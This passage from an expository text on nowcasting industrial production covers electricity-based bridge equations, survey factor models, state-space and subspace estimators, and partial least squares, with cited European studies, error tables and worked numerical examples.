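Assunção and Fernandes (2022), in *Nowcasting the Portuguese GDP with Monthly Data*, filled the gaps with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for separating a smooth trend from short-term movements. Their equations predicted about as well as a model with factors from preselected indicators. Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, avoided filling gaps by writing thirteen equations, one for each week of the quarter, using only the data available by that week. Each indicator's weight can then suit the week of the forecast, but there are many more coefficients to estimate.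 Barhoumi and colleagues likewise found that changing the equations during the quarter was better than keeping the same ones.

For monthly production, the equivalent would be one equation for the day the surveys come out and another for the day last month's index appears. The first could use gₜ₋₂ instead of gₜ₋₁, which would not be published yet.

### Why electricity, and what to correct for

Factories cannot easily replace electricity in the short run, and grid operators publish consumption data almost immediately. Mexico's statistical office bases an early estimate of manufacturing output on an electricity indicator, according to *A nowcasting approach to generate timely estimates of Mexican economic activity* (2021).

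Galdi, Casarin and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting industrial production using linear and non-linear models of electricity demand*, separate industrial electricity use from the effects of weather and the calendar on total consumption. Demand is lowest at about 18 °C and rises on either side as people use heating or cooling. A linear temperature term would miss this, so they count degrees below 18 °C (heating degree days) and above it (cooling degree days) separately. For the calendar, they drop weekends and use only the first four weeks of each month, so that every month has 20 weekdays. Separate terms for the seasons, August and December capture the remaining regular pattern. The remaining change in consumption should mostly reflect production.

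Holidays need a further correction. In 2015 the Italian holiday of 8 December fell on a Tuesday, and many workers also took the Monday off. Corradini (2019), in *A Set of State–Space Models at a High Disaggregation Level*, points out that Istat's calendar adjustment ignores such long weekends, and adds a variable for each of them.

Galdi and colleagues tested their equations on the 96 months from 2014 to 2021. They also tried a Markov-switching version, which uses one set of coefficients for quiet periods and another for turbulent ones, and estimates which set applies in each month. The table shows the RMSFE in index points.

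| | Autoregression | Electricity, linear | Electricity, switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **86 calm months** | | | |
| Italy | 1.31 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| Germany | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.61 |
| Spain | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| **March to December 2020** | | | |
| Italy | 17.94 | 14.90 | 12.13 |
| Germany | 9.47 | 7.75 | 6.85 |
| Spain | 11.70 | 9.00 | 7.53 |

Adding electricity made the forecasts slightly worse in calm months. The linear equation beat the autoregression for Italy over the whole period, with an RMSFE of 5.06 against 5.92, but ten months of 2020 account for about 96% of the autoregression's squared errors. The autoregression also had an unfair advantage because it used the previous month's production, which would not yet have been published. The switching model failed to predict the collapse in March 2020 and improved only in the months that followed. When Galdi and colleagues fitted the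 switching model to all the Italian data, electricity had no significant effect in quiet periods.

In the same test with survey data for Italy, the equations with business confidence and with production expectations had RMSFEs of 1.37 and 1.35 in calm months, better than electricity's 1.67 but no better than the autoregression. In 2020 they did worse than the linear electricity equation. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of month is coming has a reason to include both surveys and electricity.

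Electricity data are available by the hour, so monthly totals may waste information. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regressions use the higher-frequency figures directly. A bridge equation converts an indicator to the target's frequency with weights largely fixed by arithmetic, such as the 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 above, whereas MIDAS estimates the weights. It often makes the weight on lag k proportional to exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²), so that two parameters describe any number of lags. Schumacher notes two other differences. Bridge equations predict the missing indicator values and then the target, while MIDAS skips the indicator forecasts and estimates a separate equation for each horizon. MIDAS can also include indicator values from the current quarter in the estimation, which bridge equations typically leave out. Neither method was consistently better for euro-area GDP, but averages of many single-indicator forecasts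 were stable over time. When the target and indicators are both monthly, no weights are needed, so MIDAS helps only with weekly or daily data. When Galdi and colleagues tried weekly electricity data, the RMSFE for Italy was 5.11, about the same as with monthly data, and a version with 38 coefficients was worse than the autoregression.

### Electricity against surveys in Italy

Efficient motors, or a shift from steel to clothing production, can change how much power a country uses per unit of output. Predictions from an equation with a fixed electricity coefficient will then drift away from the index. Marchetti and Parigi (1998) studied this problem at the Bank of Italy in *Energy Consumption, Survey Data and the Prediction of Industrial Production in Italy*, and the 2000 journal version covers 1986 to 1997.

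Their electricity equation included a cubic trend, with terms in time, time squared and time cubed. Such a curve can bend twice, so it can follow a slow change in the relationship between power and output. They found that the trend mostly captured the changing electricity coefficient. To check this, they used a smooth transition model, in which the coefficient moves gradually from one value to another along an S-shaped curve. This model described the change well but did not improve the forecasts. One likely reason is that the coefficient hardly moves over a month or two, so both models use nearly the same value. A cubic trend would be a worse choice for long horizons because it eventually rises or falls steeply.

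Marchetti and Parigi then built rival models from different business surveys and also combined the forecasts of several models. On the basic accuracy statistics, no other single model and no combination of forecasts beat the linear electricity equation. On a wider set of criteria, however, using all the information had advantages, and the best forecasts came from a single equation that included both electricity and survey data.

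These conclusions are compatible because a less accurate forecast can still contain information that the better one lacks, which is what encompassing tests look for. Marchetti and Parigi cite Ray Fair and Robert Shiller, who proposed regressing the actual outcome on both forecasts at once. If both coefficients differ from zero, each forecast contains information that the other lacks.

Suppose the electricity forecast has an RMSFE of 1 and the survey forecast 1.5. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average puts 31% on the survey forecast and has an RMSFE of 0.83, so the worse forecast is still useful. If the correlation is 0.67, the best weight on the survey forecast is zero. The forecaster has to estimate the weights from a short record, and errors in those estimates can cancel the gain. Unlike an average, a single equation re-estimates the electricity coefficient once the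 survey data are included. Bulligan and colleagues later found that simple averages often improved on their components, mainly at short horizons.

The competing nowcasts published by two Italian institutes show how such methods perform in practice. Bruno and Lupi collected the electricity-based estimates of IRS and the survey-based estimates of Confindustria for 1998 to early 2001. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average miss regardless of sign, in percentage points of annual growth. Because the two series cover slightly different months, each has its own ARIMA benchmark.

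| | Two steps ahead | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IRS, electricity | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| ARIMA, same months | 1.32 | 1.56 |
| Confindustria, survey | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| ARIMA, same months | 1.31 | 1.59 |

IRS made its two-step estimate with only part of the month's electricity data, and it was much worse than extrapolation. Its one-step estimate was a little better than the benchmark. Neither institute published a two-step estimate for August, the hardest month. Bruno and Lupi's model was more accurate on average than the IRS figures, but their encompassing tests indicated that those figures contained information that would have improved the model's forecasts. Electricity data forecast poorly on their own but were useful in combination with other information, much as surveys were for Marchetti and Parigi.

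### The whole index or its parts

A forecaster can also write one equation for each industry group and add up the results with the index weights. Each group can then have its own indicator, and the total is more accurate if the groups' errors partly cancel. With two equally large groups and an RMSFE of 2 for each, the total has an RMSFE of 1.41 if the errors are unrelated and 2 if they are always identical. A recession hits most industries at once, so the errors will probably cancel least in recessions, when accuracy matters most.

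Corradini built such a system for Italy. The forecasts for intermediate and capital goods, which make up 61% of the index, use the distance lorries travel on German toll roads, on the assumption that German and Italian factories supply each other. The non-durable goods forecast uses industrial gas consumption, and the energy forecast uses daily electricity and gas data. In a test from 2008 to 2018, the sum of the group forecasts beat an autoregression for the whole index at horizons of one to three months, though the autoregression remained competitive at three. The sum also beat a model of the whole index with variables for long weekends. Groups without a timely indicator of their own were hard to forecast. The more elaborate equations sometimes produced no estimate, for instance when German and Italian car production diverged in August 2009, and Corradini then used a simpler version.

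Bulligan and colleagues also found that additional indicators helped in models of individual industry groups, provided the estimation window covered a complete business cycle, which lasts about seven years in Italy. A window that long has only about 84 monthly observations for estimating several equations.

The same choice arises across countries. Bruno and Lupi's 2003 study predicted production in France, Germany and Italy and combined the three into a euro-area forecast, which was more accurate than a direct forecast of the euro-area index. The national equations can pick up shocks that hit only one country, and a forecaster can replace any one of them when a better model becomes available. But their test covered only 18 months, so a few unusual months could have determined the result.

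## Extracting common factors from many survey series

A bridge equation can include two or three survey balances, but the surveys provide far more. Seven monthly questions, split by three industry groups and four regions, yield 84 series. A regression on all of them with 120 months of data would leave only about 35 degrees of freedom.

The balances also move together. *Using Factor Models to Construct Composite Indicators from BCS Data* (Gayer and Genet, 2006), a study for the European Commission, found correlations of 85–94% between pairs of the euro area's industry balances. If five balances all have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the standard error of each regression coefficient is 2.8 times as large as it would be with unrelated balances. The estimates from 120 months of data are then about as precise as those from 15 months of unrelated balances. They change a lot as new months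 are added, and two nearly identical balances can get large coefficients of opposite signs.

Vector autoregressions run out of data even faster as series are added, because each series needs its own equation. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, count 610 parameters in a one-lag model of 20 series and 15,050 in one of 100 series. Factor methods avoid this by replacing the many series with one or a few common factors.

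### The factor model

The model splits each balance into two parts:

zᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + uᵢₜ

Here zᵢₜ is balance i in month t, standardised by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Fₜ is the factor, which is the same for all balances. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly balance i responds to the factor, and uᵢₜ is the balance's own component. If the factor has a variance of one, the loading is also the correlation between the balance and the factor, and its square is the share of the balance's variance that the factor explains. With a loading of 0.9, the factor explains 81% of the variance and the balance's own component explains the rest.

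The forecaster observes only the balances and has to estimate everything on the right-hand side. This is possible because the components specific to each balance tend to cancel when many balances are averaged. A single balance with a loading of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.9 with the factor, compared with 0.98 for the average of five such balances and 0.99 for the average of 20.

The series' own components cancel out only if they are largely unrelated. Charles Spearman, who introduced factor models in 1904 to explain scores on mental tests, assumed they were completely unrelated. Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild showed in 1983 that limited correlation does no harm when the number of series is large. Correlation can be a problem in a survey, because the balances for total and export orders also move together for reasons other than the business cycle.

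The data do not determine the factor's sign or scale, since doubling the factor and halving every loading gives the same balances. A program may therefore return a factor that rises in recessions, and the forecaster then reverses its sign. With two or more factors, many different sets of factors fit the data equally well, so the second factor often has no obvious economic meaning.

### Static principal components

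Principal components are the simplest way to estimate the factor:

1. Standardise the balances, so that the most volatile ones do not dominate.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair.
3. Find the weights, with squares adding up to one, that give the weighted sum of the balances the largest possible variance. Mathematically, these weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance is its largest eigenvalue.
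4. Apply the weights to each month's balances. The result is the first principal component.

The next component has the largest variance among all weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Suppose that order books, expected production and stocks (with the sign reversed) all have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. The largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8. The total variance of three standardised series is 3, so the first principal component explains 93% of it. All three weights are equal, so the component is a rescaled simple average. Replacing stocks with a balance of price expectations that has a correlation of only 0.3 with the other two series changes the weights to 0.66, 0.66 and 0.37 and lowers the explained share to 69%.

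This arithmetic probably explains why two indicators that the Commission publishes are nearly identical. The industrial confidence indicator is a simple average of three balances, while the Business Climate Indicator, which the Commission has calculated since 2001, is a factor drawn from five. Gayer and Genet found a correlation of more than 0.99 between them. Their correlations with the annual growth of euro-area industrial production were 0.91 and 0.92. The two sometimes move in opposite directions, as in December 2004, when the factor rose and the average fell. In individual countries, factors drawn from all the available questions improved more clearly on the simple averages, especially for consumers and services.

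Principal component analysis requires a complete table of stationary series, but it works even with more series than months. It does not use the order of the months, so shuffling the rows of the table would leave the weights unchanged. A survey balance that moves three months ahead of the others therefore gets a low weight, although it might be the most useful one to a forecaster.

James Stock and Mark Watson proposed an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm for filling in missing months, which Marcellino and Schumacher (2007) describe in *Factor-MIDAS for Now- and Forecasting with Ragged-Edge Data*. The forecaster fills the gaps with guesses, calculates the factor, replaces each guess with the value the factor implies, and repeats until the values barely change. If October's factor is −0.5 and a series has a loading of 0.8, the algorithm fills in −0.4. The filled-in value adds no information,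 but it lets the forecaster use the series that have been published. All the balances from one survey come out on the same day, so gaps matter mostly when the forecaster combines surveys with hard data.

### Dynamic principal components

Firms usually lower their production plans before they report lower output, and they cut jobs later still. Gayer and Genet left out employment expectations because they lagged behind the other questions. Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Lucrezia Reichlin proposed a model in 2000 that allows for such delays by letting each balance respond to past values of the factor as well as the current one:

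zᵢₜ = λᵢ₀Fₜ + λᵢ₁Fₜ₋₁ + λᵢ₂Fₜ₋₂ + uᵢₜ

The estimation is done in the frequency domain, treating each series as a sum of waves of different lengths. Crosilla and colleagues, who used the method on Italian surveys, describe its stages. The forecaster measures how the series move together at various leads and lags, and converts the results into one matrix for each wavelength. At each wavelength, principal components of the matrix separate the common movement from the series' own movements. Converting back gives one covariance matrix for the common parts and another for the series' own parts. The last stage finds the weights that maximize common variance relative to own variance, so noisy series count for less.

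The 2000 version needed data from future months as well as past ones, which made it useless for the latest month. The four economists later added the last stage, which uses only existing data. The method still requires more decisions than static principal components, such as how many lags to allow. It also has to estimate long cycles from short samples, and ten years of data contain only two or three business cycles.

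When a series is missing its latest months, Filippo Altissimo and colleagues shift it forward until its last value lines up with those of the other series. For example, if a series is published two months late, its September value goes in the November row. This method is simple, but Marcellino and Schumacher point out that it makes the correlations between series depend on the release calendar. If a statistical office changes its publication dates, the estimated factor can change too.

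### State-space models

A state-space model adds an equation for how the factor itself develops, for example

Fₜ = φFₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where φ measures how persistent the factor is and εₜ is a random shock. The Kalman filter then estimates the factor month by month. It predicts the factor from its past, compares the balances this implies with those published, and corrects the prediction.

Suppose φ is 0.9, the October factor is known to be −1.0, and the factor's shocks have a variance of 0.19. The predicted factor for November is −0.9, so a balance with a loading of 0.9 should be −0.81. If it is actually −0.45, the surprise is 0.36. Part of the surprise may reflect the factor and part the balance's own component, which also has a variance of 0.19. The filter weighs the two variances and raises the estimate of the factor by half the surprise, to −0.72. If five such balances all show the same surprise,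 it is less likely to be noise, and the estimate rises to −0.58. If no balance is available, the estimate stays at −0.9.

The filter corrects its prediction with whatever data have been published, so missing months need no special treatment. In a LUISS working paper on value added in euro-area industry, Frale used this property to combine monthly surveys with quarterly accounts, treating months without a quarterly figure as missing.

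The filter needs values for the loadings, the persistence and the variances. With a handful of balances, maximum likelihood can estimate them by finding the values that make the observed data most probable, but this becomes slow with many series. Catherine Doz, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin developed a faster method for large datasets. It estimates the factor with principal components, obtains the loadings and the persistence from ordinary regressions, and then runs the Kalman filter once with these values. The regressions still need a stretch of months without gaps.

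Subspace algorithms, which come from engineering, estimate factors without a numerical search for parameter values. Kapetanios and Marcellino (2006), in *A Parametric Estimation Method for Dynamic Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, regress every series on the past values of all the series. They then use a singular value decomposition, a technique related to principal components, to find the few combinations of past values that contain most of the predictive power, and use these as the factors. The factor dated November therefore uses survey balances only up to October, so a nowcaster who wants to include November's balances has to use the factor dated December.

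The regressions need many months relative to the number of series. With 20 balances and three lags of each, every regression has 60 explanatory variables. Kapetanios and Marcellino offer a modified version of the method for datasets with more series than months, and fill gaps in the data with the EM algorithm.

### How many factors to keep

The simplest rule is to keep adding principal components until they explain 80% or 90% of the variance. Another is the scree plot, a chart of the eigenvalues in descending order, in which the forecaster looks for the point where the curve flattens. Both rules involve judgement. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed a formal criterion in 2002, which picks the number of factors k that minimises

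ln V(k) + k · g,  with  g = (N + T)/(NT) · ln(NT/(N + T))

where V(k) is the average squared part of the data that k factors leave unexplained, N the number of series and T the number of months. The term g is the penalty for each additional factor.

This criterion needs many series. With six balances and 120 months, g is 0.305, so an extra factor has to reduce the unexplained part by at least 26%. After the first factor, five principal components remain, and the largest always explains at least a fifth of the rest. A little correlation between the balances' own components is enough to raise that share above 26%. A fourth factor would always pass, because it explains at least a third of what the first three leave. With 84 balances the threshold falls to about 8%, but a typical remaining principal component explains only about 1%. In the simulations in *Consistent estimation of high-dimensional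 factor models when the factor number is over-estimated* (2018), the criterion missed the true number of factors when the series' own components were moderately correlated, especially when there were few series.

Kapetanios and Marcellino derived a similar criterion for subspace factors. In dynamic models the forecaster also chooses the number of lags, and one factor with two lags is as flexible as three static factors. Crosilla and colleagues preferred the model with one factor and two lags.

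Most studies of European business surveys keep a single factor. That factor explains more than 90% of the variance in the euro-area industry survey, but on average only a little over half in the Italian surveys, which cover five sectors. Crosilla and colleagues still kept one, because combining several would have required weights taken from the series they wanted to track. A second factor may also reflect a quirk of the survey unrelated to output, such as a misunderstanding that affects several questions. Broader datasets justify more factors. *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* (2025) uses eight, drawn from 122 US series over 480 months, to forecast US industrial production.

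### From six balances to a production forecast

The 2003 study by Bruno and Lupi shows a state-space factor at work. For France and for Germany they took six seasonally adjusted balances from January 1985 to March 2002, a total of 207 months, and reduced them to one factor per country. They assumed that the factor follows a stochastic cycle, a wave whose height and timing vary at random:

cₜ = ρ(cos ω · cₜ₋₁ + sin ω · c*ₜ₋₁) + κₜ
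c*ₜ = ρ(−sin ω · cₜ₋₁ + cos ω · c*ₜ₋₁) + κ*ₜ

The factor is cₜ, and c*ₜ is an auxiliary series that tracks the position in the cycle. Each month the pair rotates by the angle ω, shrinks slightly because ρ is below 1, and receives random shocks κₜ and κ*ₜ. The estimates of ρ were 0.985 for France and 0.992 for Germany. The estimated angles imply that a full cycle takes about 55 months in France and 48 in Germany.

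Each balance also has its own component, which depends on its value a month earlier. The table gives the loadings and the persistence of these components.

| Balance | Loading, France | Loading, Germany | Persistence, France | Persistence, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent production | 0.164 | 0.132 | 0.176 | −0.293 |
| Order books | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| Export order books | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.872 | 0.981 |
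| Stocks | −0.134 | −0.110 | 0.694 | 0.935 |
| Expected production | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.657 | 0.724 |
| Expected selling prices | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.931 | 0.920 |

The loadings look small because Bruno and Lupi set the variance of the monthly shocks to one, which gives the factor a much larger variance. For France, the model implies that the factor has a standard deviation of about 5.8. A rise of that size in the factor raises the balance for recent production by 0.95 of its own standard deviation, but the balance for prices by only 0.40. Stocks have a negative loading, as expected.

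When German firms' view of their order books departs from the common cycle, half of the gap remains more than four years later. A simple average of the survey series would include this gap in the indicator, whereas the factor model attributes it to the order-book question.

Bruno and Lupi then put both factors into one vector autoregression with the annual growth of French and German production, so that French surveys could help predict German output. They estimated the model on data up to September 2000 and forecast the 18 months from October 2000 to March 2002, re-estimating the factors each month with the data available by then. For Italy they used their earlier model, which has no factor but includes production expectations and rail freight. They combined the three countries' forecasts into a euro-area forecast using estimated weights of 0.42 for Germany, 0.35 for France and 0.24 for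 Italy, plus a slowly changing term for the other members.

They compared this forecast with two direct forecasts, one from a vector autoregression of euro-area production with a euro-area survey factor and one from an ARMA model without survey data. The table shows the RMSFE in percentage points of annual growth.

| | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.70 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
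| Germany | 1.53 | 2.15 | 3.31 |
| Italy | 1.38 | 1.55 | 2.28 |
| Euro area, three countries combined | 1.11 | 1.49 | 1.94 |
| Euro area, direct with survey factor | 1.56 | 2.06 | 2.39 |
| Euro area, direct ARMA | 2.02 | 2.21 | 1.66 |

Combining the countries reduced the error of the direct survey model by 29% at one month and 19% at six. The RMSFE relative to the ARMA model was 0.55 at one month but 1.17 at six. Bruno and Lupi thought the ARMA model's success at six months was a fluke of the small sample. Its failure at one month looks just as odd. Its average error was 1.42 points and its average absolute error 1.65, so it must have missed in the same direction almost every month, which made it an easy benchmark to beat.

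The test also provides little evidence about the factors themselves. Bruno and Lupi gave no benchmark for France or Germany, and the Italian model without a factor had smaller errors at one and three months, though Italian output may have been easier to predict in that period. The only comparison between a survey factor and a model without surveys is between the two direct euro-area forecasts, where the factor improved accuracy at one and three months.

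Vector autoregressions are also limited for nowcasting because they use only past values. A forecast for November leaves out November's survey even when it has already been published, whereas a single equation for production can include it.

### Does the choice of estimator matter?

*Forecasting the industrial production using alternative factor models and business survey data* (Costantini, 2013) uses single equations to predict Italy's industrial production index from business survey factors. It compares factors extracted with static principal components, dynamic principal components and a subspace algorithm. All three sets beat a simple autoregression in every specification, and the subspace factors produced the best forecasts. One possible reason is that subspace algorithms select the combinations of series that best predict the future, rather than those that best describe the present,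 as static principal components do.

*Forecasting German GDP using alternative factor models based on large datasets* (Schumacher, 2005) compared the same methods on a large quarterly dataset and found that dynamic and subspace factors beat static ones in most cases. *A forecasting performance comparison of dynamic factor models* (Della Marra, 2017) tested static and dynamic methods on monthly EU data. In the version in Della Marra's doctoral thesis, with 176 series, no method was consistently best for industrial production, but all of them beat an autoregression with four lags. Marcellino and Schumacher used about 100 monthly German series and found that the EM algorithm, realigned dynamic components and the Kalman filter produced GDP nowcasts of similar accuracy.

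In the Italian industry survey, the choice of series affected the factors' correlation with industrial production growth more than the choice of estimator did. The table shows the correlations Crosilla and colleagues found between their factors and the annual growth of industrial production in the same month, from 1991 to 2007. Their simple confidence indicator had a correlation of 0.71.

| Series used | Static factor analysis | Static principal components | Dynamic factors |
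|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Balances and "same" shares | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Balances and "same" shares, preselected | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Within each row the correlations differ by at most 0.04. Adding the "same" shares lowered them, and dropping the series weakly related to production raised them by about 0.15. Part of that gain arises because Crosilla and colleagues selected the series by their correlation with the same production figures they used for the evaluation. The gain is still a reason to consider production when choosing the series, as with targeted predictors, or when calculating the factor, as in partial least squares.

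## Adding survey factors to the bridge equation

A bridge equation with two or three balances leaves out most of the survey, and a factor drawn only from the survey leaves out electricity use and past production. A factor-augmented bridge model combines the two:

gₜ = a + b·gₜ₋₁ + c·xₜ + d·Fₜ + eₜ

Here gₜ is again monthly growth in production, and xₜ is the growth of electricity consumption or another hard indicator. Fₜ, a factor computed from a large panel of survey series, replaces the individual balances. Girardi, Guardabascio and Ventura (2016) built such a model for the Italian index in *Factor augmented bridge models (FABM) and soft indicators to forecast italian industrial production*. It forecast better than ordinary bridge equations, and they attribute this to the large amount of manufacturing survey data included through the factor.

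The forecaster goes through these steps every month:

1. Put the survey series into a table, make sure each is stationary, and standardise them.
2. Compute one or a few factors from the table, up to the latest survey.
3. Estimate the equation on the months for which the official production figure exists.
4. Estimate growth for any month between the last official figure and the month of interest.
5. Insert the latest electricity figure and factor value to obtain the nowcast.

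The forecaster has to repeat the second and third steps together, because each new survey slightly changes the factor's past values and can flip its sign. A coefficient estimated with October's version of the factor therefore does not fit November's.

Electricity growth enters the bridge equation as a separate term with its own coefficient. It could go into the survey panel instead, but it would then have little influence on the factor. For example, if the panel holds 20 balances with a loading of 0.9 each and electricity growth has a loading of only 0.3, electricity would get less than 2% of the total weight in the first principal component.

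A factor built from those 20 balances lets the forecaster estimate one survey coefficient from the production data instead of 20. The standardised factor gives each balance a weight of about 0.055, so a factor coefficient of 0.4 implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in one balance has an effect of about 0.02 percentage points. However, the relative sizes of the 20 effects are fixed before the production data are used.

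### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this nowcast are invented, and the constant is zero. The factor is measured in standard deviations, so −0.8 means the survey is clearly weaker than usual.

| Term | Coefficient | Value | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production growth, month before | −0.3 | −1.0% | +0.30 |
| Electricity growth | 0.6 | −0.5% | −0.30 |
| Survey factor | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
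| **Estimated growth (%)** | | | **−0.32** |

The rebound expected after last month's fall cancels the effect of weaker electricity use, so the whole estimate comes from the survey.

Two of the three inputs are estimates. As in any bridge equation, last month's growth of −1.0% comes from an earlier run of the same equation. If output was actually unchanged that month, the nowcast should have been −0.62%.

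The error in the factor matters less here. The average of five balances with loadings of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.98 with the true factor, which leaves an error of about 0.2 standard deviations. Multiplied by the coefficient of 0.4, this is 0.08 percentage points. Noise in the factor also lowers the estimated coefficient. The reduction is negligible at a correlation of 0.98, but at 0.7 the survey would lose about a third of its effect.

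### Why principal components can miss what matters

Principal components use only the survey series, so the factor is the same whether the target is production, employment or prices. The forecaster brings in the target only when estimating the equation. Boldrini and Hillebrand (2015), in *Supervision in Factor Models Using a Large Number of Predictors*, call this the two-step procedure and look for ways to "supervise" the factor by letting the target influence how it is built.

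An invented example with three survey series shows what can go wrong. The balances for order books and production plans have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with output growth. The balance for overtime is uncorrelated with either of them but has a correlation of 0.5 with output growth. All the series, including output growth, are standardised.

The correlation matrix of the three balances has eigenvalues of 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. The first principal component is the sum of order books and plans, divided by √2, so it gives no weight to overtime, the best predictor of the three. It explains 60% of the variance of the three balances. Its covariance with output is 0.6/√2 = 0.42, so it explains 0.42²/1.8, or 10%, of output's variance.

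The second principal component is the overtime balance itself, so a forecaster who kept two components would recover everything, but forecasters using business surveys usually keep only one. The problem gets worse in a larger panel. If ten more series were unrelated to everything, including output, each would have an eigenvalue of 1.0, like overtime, and the forecaster could not tell from the correlation matrix which of the eleven to keep.

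Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, assume that the target can depend directly on every series in the panel, whereas earlier theoretical work had mostly assumed that it depends on the panel only through the common factors. The part of a survey balance that it does not share with the others can then also help to predict output. If only a few series have such a direct effect, a regression on principal components cannot reach the best possible forecast, however long the sample. This is also a theoretical reason to use a factor-augmented bridge model, since a forecaster who knows which series these are can enter them alongside the factors.

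### When the factor itself is weak

Principal components also work less well when the series have little in common. Averaging 20 balances recovers the factor almost perfectly when the loadings are 0.9, but with loadings of 0.2 the average has a correlation of only 0.67 with the factor, because it still contains much of the balances' own movement. Adding more series normally raises the correlation, but if the added series are less related to the factor, so that the typical loading falls from 0.2 with 20 series to 0.09 with 100, the correlation stays at 0.67.

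Groen and Kapetanios describe this with loadings that shrink in proportion to N^(−κ), where N is the number of series. The example corresponds to κ = 0.5. At that value and above, principal components do not recover the true factor even with unlimited data. Groen and Kapetanios could guarantee good forecasts from principal components only when κ is below 0.25 and the number of months grows much faster than the number of series.

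The balances in the euro-area industry survey move so closely together that it is not a weak-factor case. The weak-factor argument applies more to panels that mix surveys with financial and foreign data, and to small factors obscured by the main one, such as one reflecting an overtime question whose balance moves separately from the others.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares chooses the weights by each series' covariance with the target. Herman Wold developed the method for regressions with many explanatory variables. The algorithm that Groen and Kapetanios describe works as follows:

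1. Standardise the survey series and subtract the average from the target.
2. Calculate the covariance of each series with the target. These covariances are the weights.
3. Multiply each series by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the first factor.
4. Regress the target and every series on this factor, and keep the residuals.
5. To get another factor, repeat the procedure with the residuals in place of the original data.

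In the three-balance example, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The factor's covariance with output is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.43, and its variance, including the correlation of 0.8 between order books and plans, is 0.574. The factor therefore explains 0.43²/0.574 = 32% of output's variance, compared with 35% for a regression on all three balances. The table shows the effect on output growth, in standard deviations, that each method implies for a rise of one standard deviation in a balance.

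| | Order books | Plans | Overtime | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 10% |
| First partial least squares factor | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 32% |
| Full regression | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 35% |

Partial least squares calculates each covariance separately, so it counts twice the information that order books and plans share and gives them too much weight. The residual from regressing output on the first factor has a covariance of −0.10 with each of order books and plans, and 0.13 with overtime. Adding a second factor with these weights corrects the overweighting and brings the explained share to the full 35%.

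Cubadda and Guardabascio (2012) explain in *A medium-N approach to macroeconomic forecasting* that a few such factors are enough when the covariances between the series and the target involve only a few of the panel's principal components, which need not be the largest. The example has two such components: the common movement of order books and plans, and overtime. Two partial least squares factors therefore capture all the information about the target, and a third would have zero weights.

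In a bridge equation, the factor should explain variation in industrial production that past production and electricity do not. Groen and Kapetanios regress the target and every series on past values of the target, then compute the factor from the residuals. The same step works for electricity. Without this step, the factor gives high weights to survey balances that mostly repeat the electricity figure.

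The forecaster can estimate these weights only on months for which industrial production is already known. On 30 November, the forecaster estimates them on data up to September and then applies them to the October and November survey balances. Principal component weights don't depend on industrial production, so the forecaster can calculate them from all the surveys published so far.

Partial least squares is also closely related to averaging many simple forecasts. If a forecaster predicts output from each balance separately, the forecasts are 0.3 times order books, 0.3 times plans and 0.5 times overtime, and their average is one third of the partial least squares factor. However, this average responds too little to the balances. Regressing output on the factor gives a forecast of 0.75 times the factor, or 2.25 times the average. Groen and Kapetanios use this relationship to explain why combinations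 of simple forecasts often do well against principal components.

### What estimated weights cost

The example uses the true values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate them. The standard error is roughly 1/√T for T months of data, or 0.14 with 48 months and 0.07 with 200. The estimated weight of order books will be larger than that of overtime about one time in eight with 48 months of data, and about one time in a hundred with 200.

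With three balances, such errors do little harm. When the forecaster has 48 months of data, they reduce the share of output's variance that the factor is expected to explain in new data from 32% to about 30%. Adding 40 series that are unrelated to output and to one another does more harm, because each gets a small weight by chance and together they add a lot of noise to the factor. By a rough calculation, the expected share drops to 13% with 48 months and 24% with 200. The fit within the estimation sample still improves, because the chance weights were estimated from those same months.

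The standard errors are larger for annual growth than for monthly growth. Annual growth and survey balances both change slowly, so neighbouring months contain much the same information. If both series have a persistence of 0.9, the standard error is about three times as large, at 0.44 with 48 months and 0.22 with 200 months. Monthly growth is noisier, but its errors hardly persist, so the simple formula holds fairly well.

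Groen and Kapetanios measured the trade-off in simulations. They estimated each model on a sample, forecast the next 100 observations, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the RMSFE of partial least squares relative to that of principal components for a panel of 50 series, with both methods using the correct number of common factors. The figures are square roots of Groen and Kapetanios's ratios of mean squared errors.

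| Observations | One factor, series explain 50% of target | One factor, 20% | Three factors, 50% | Three factors, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

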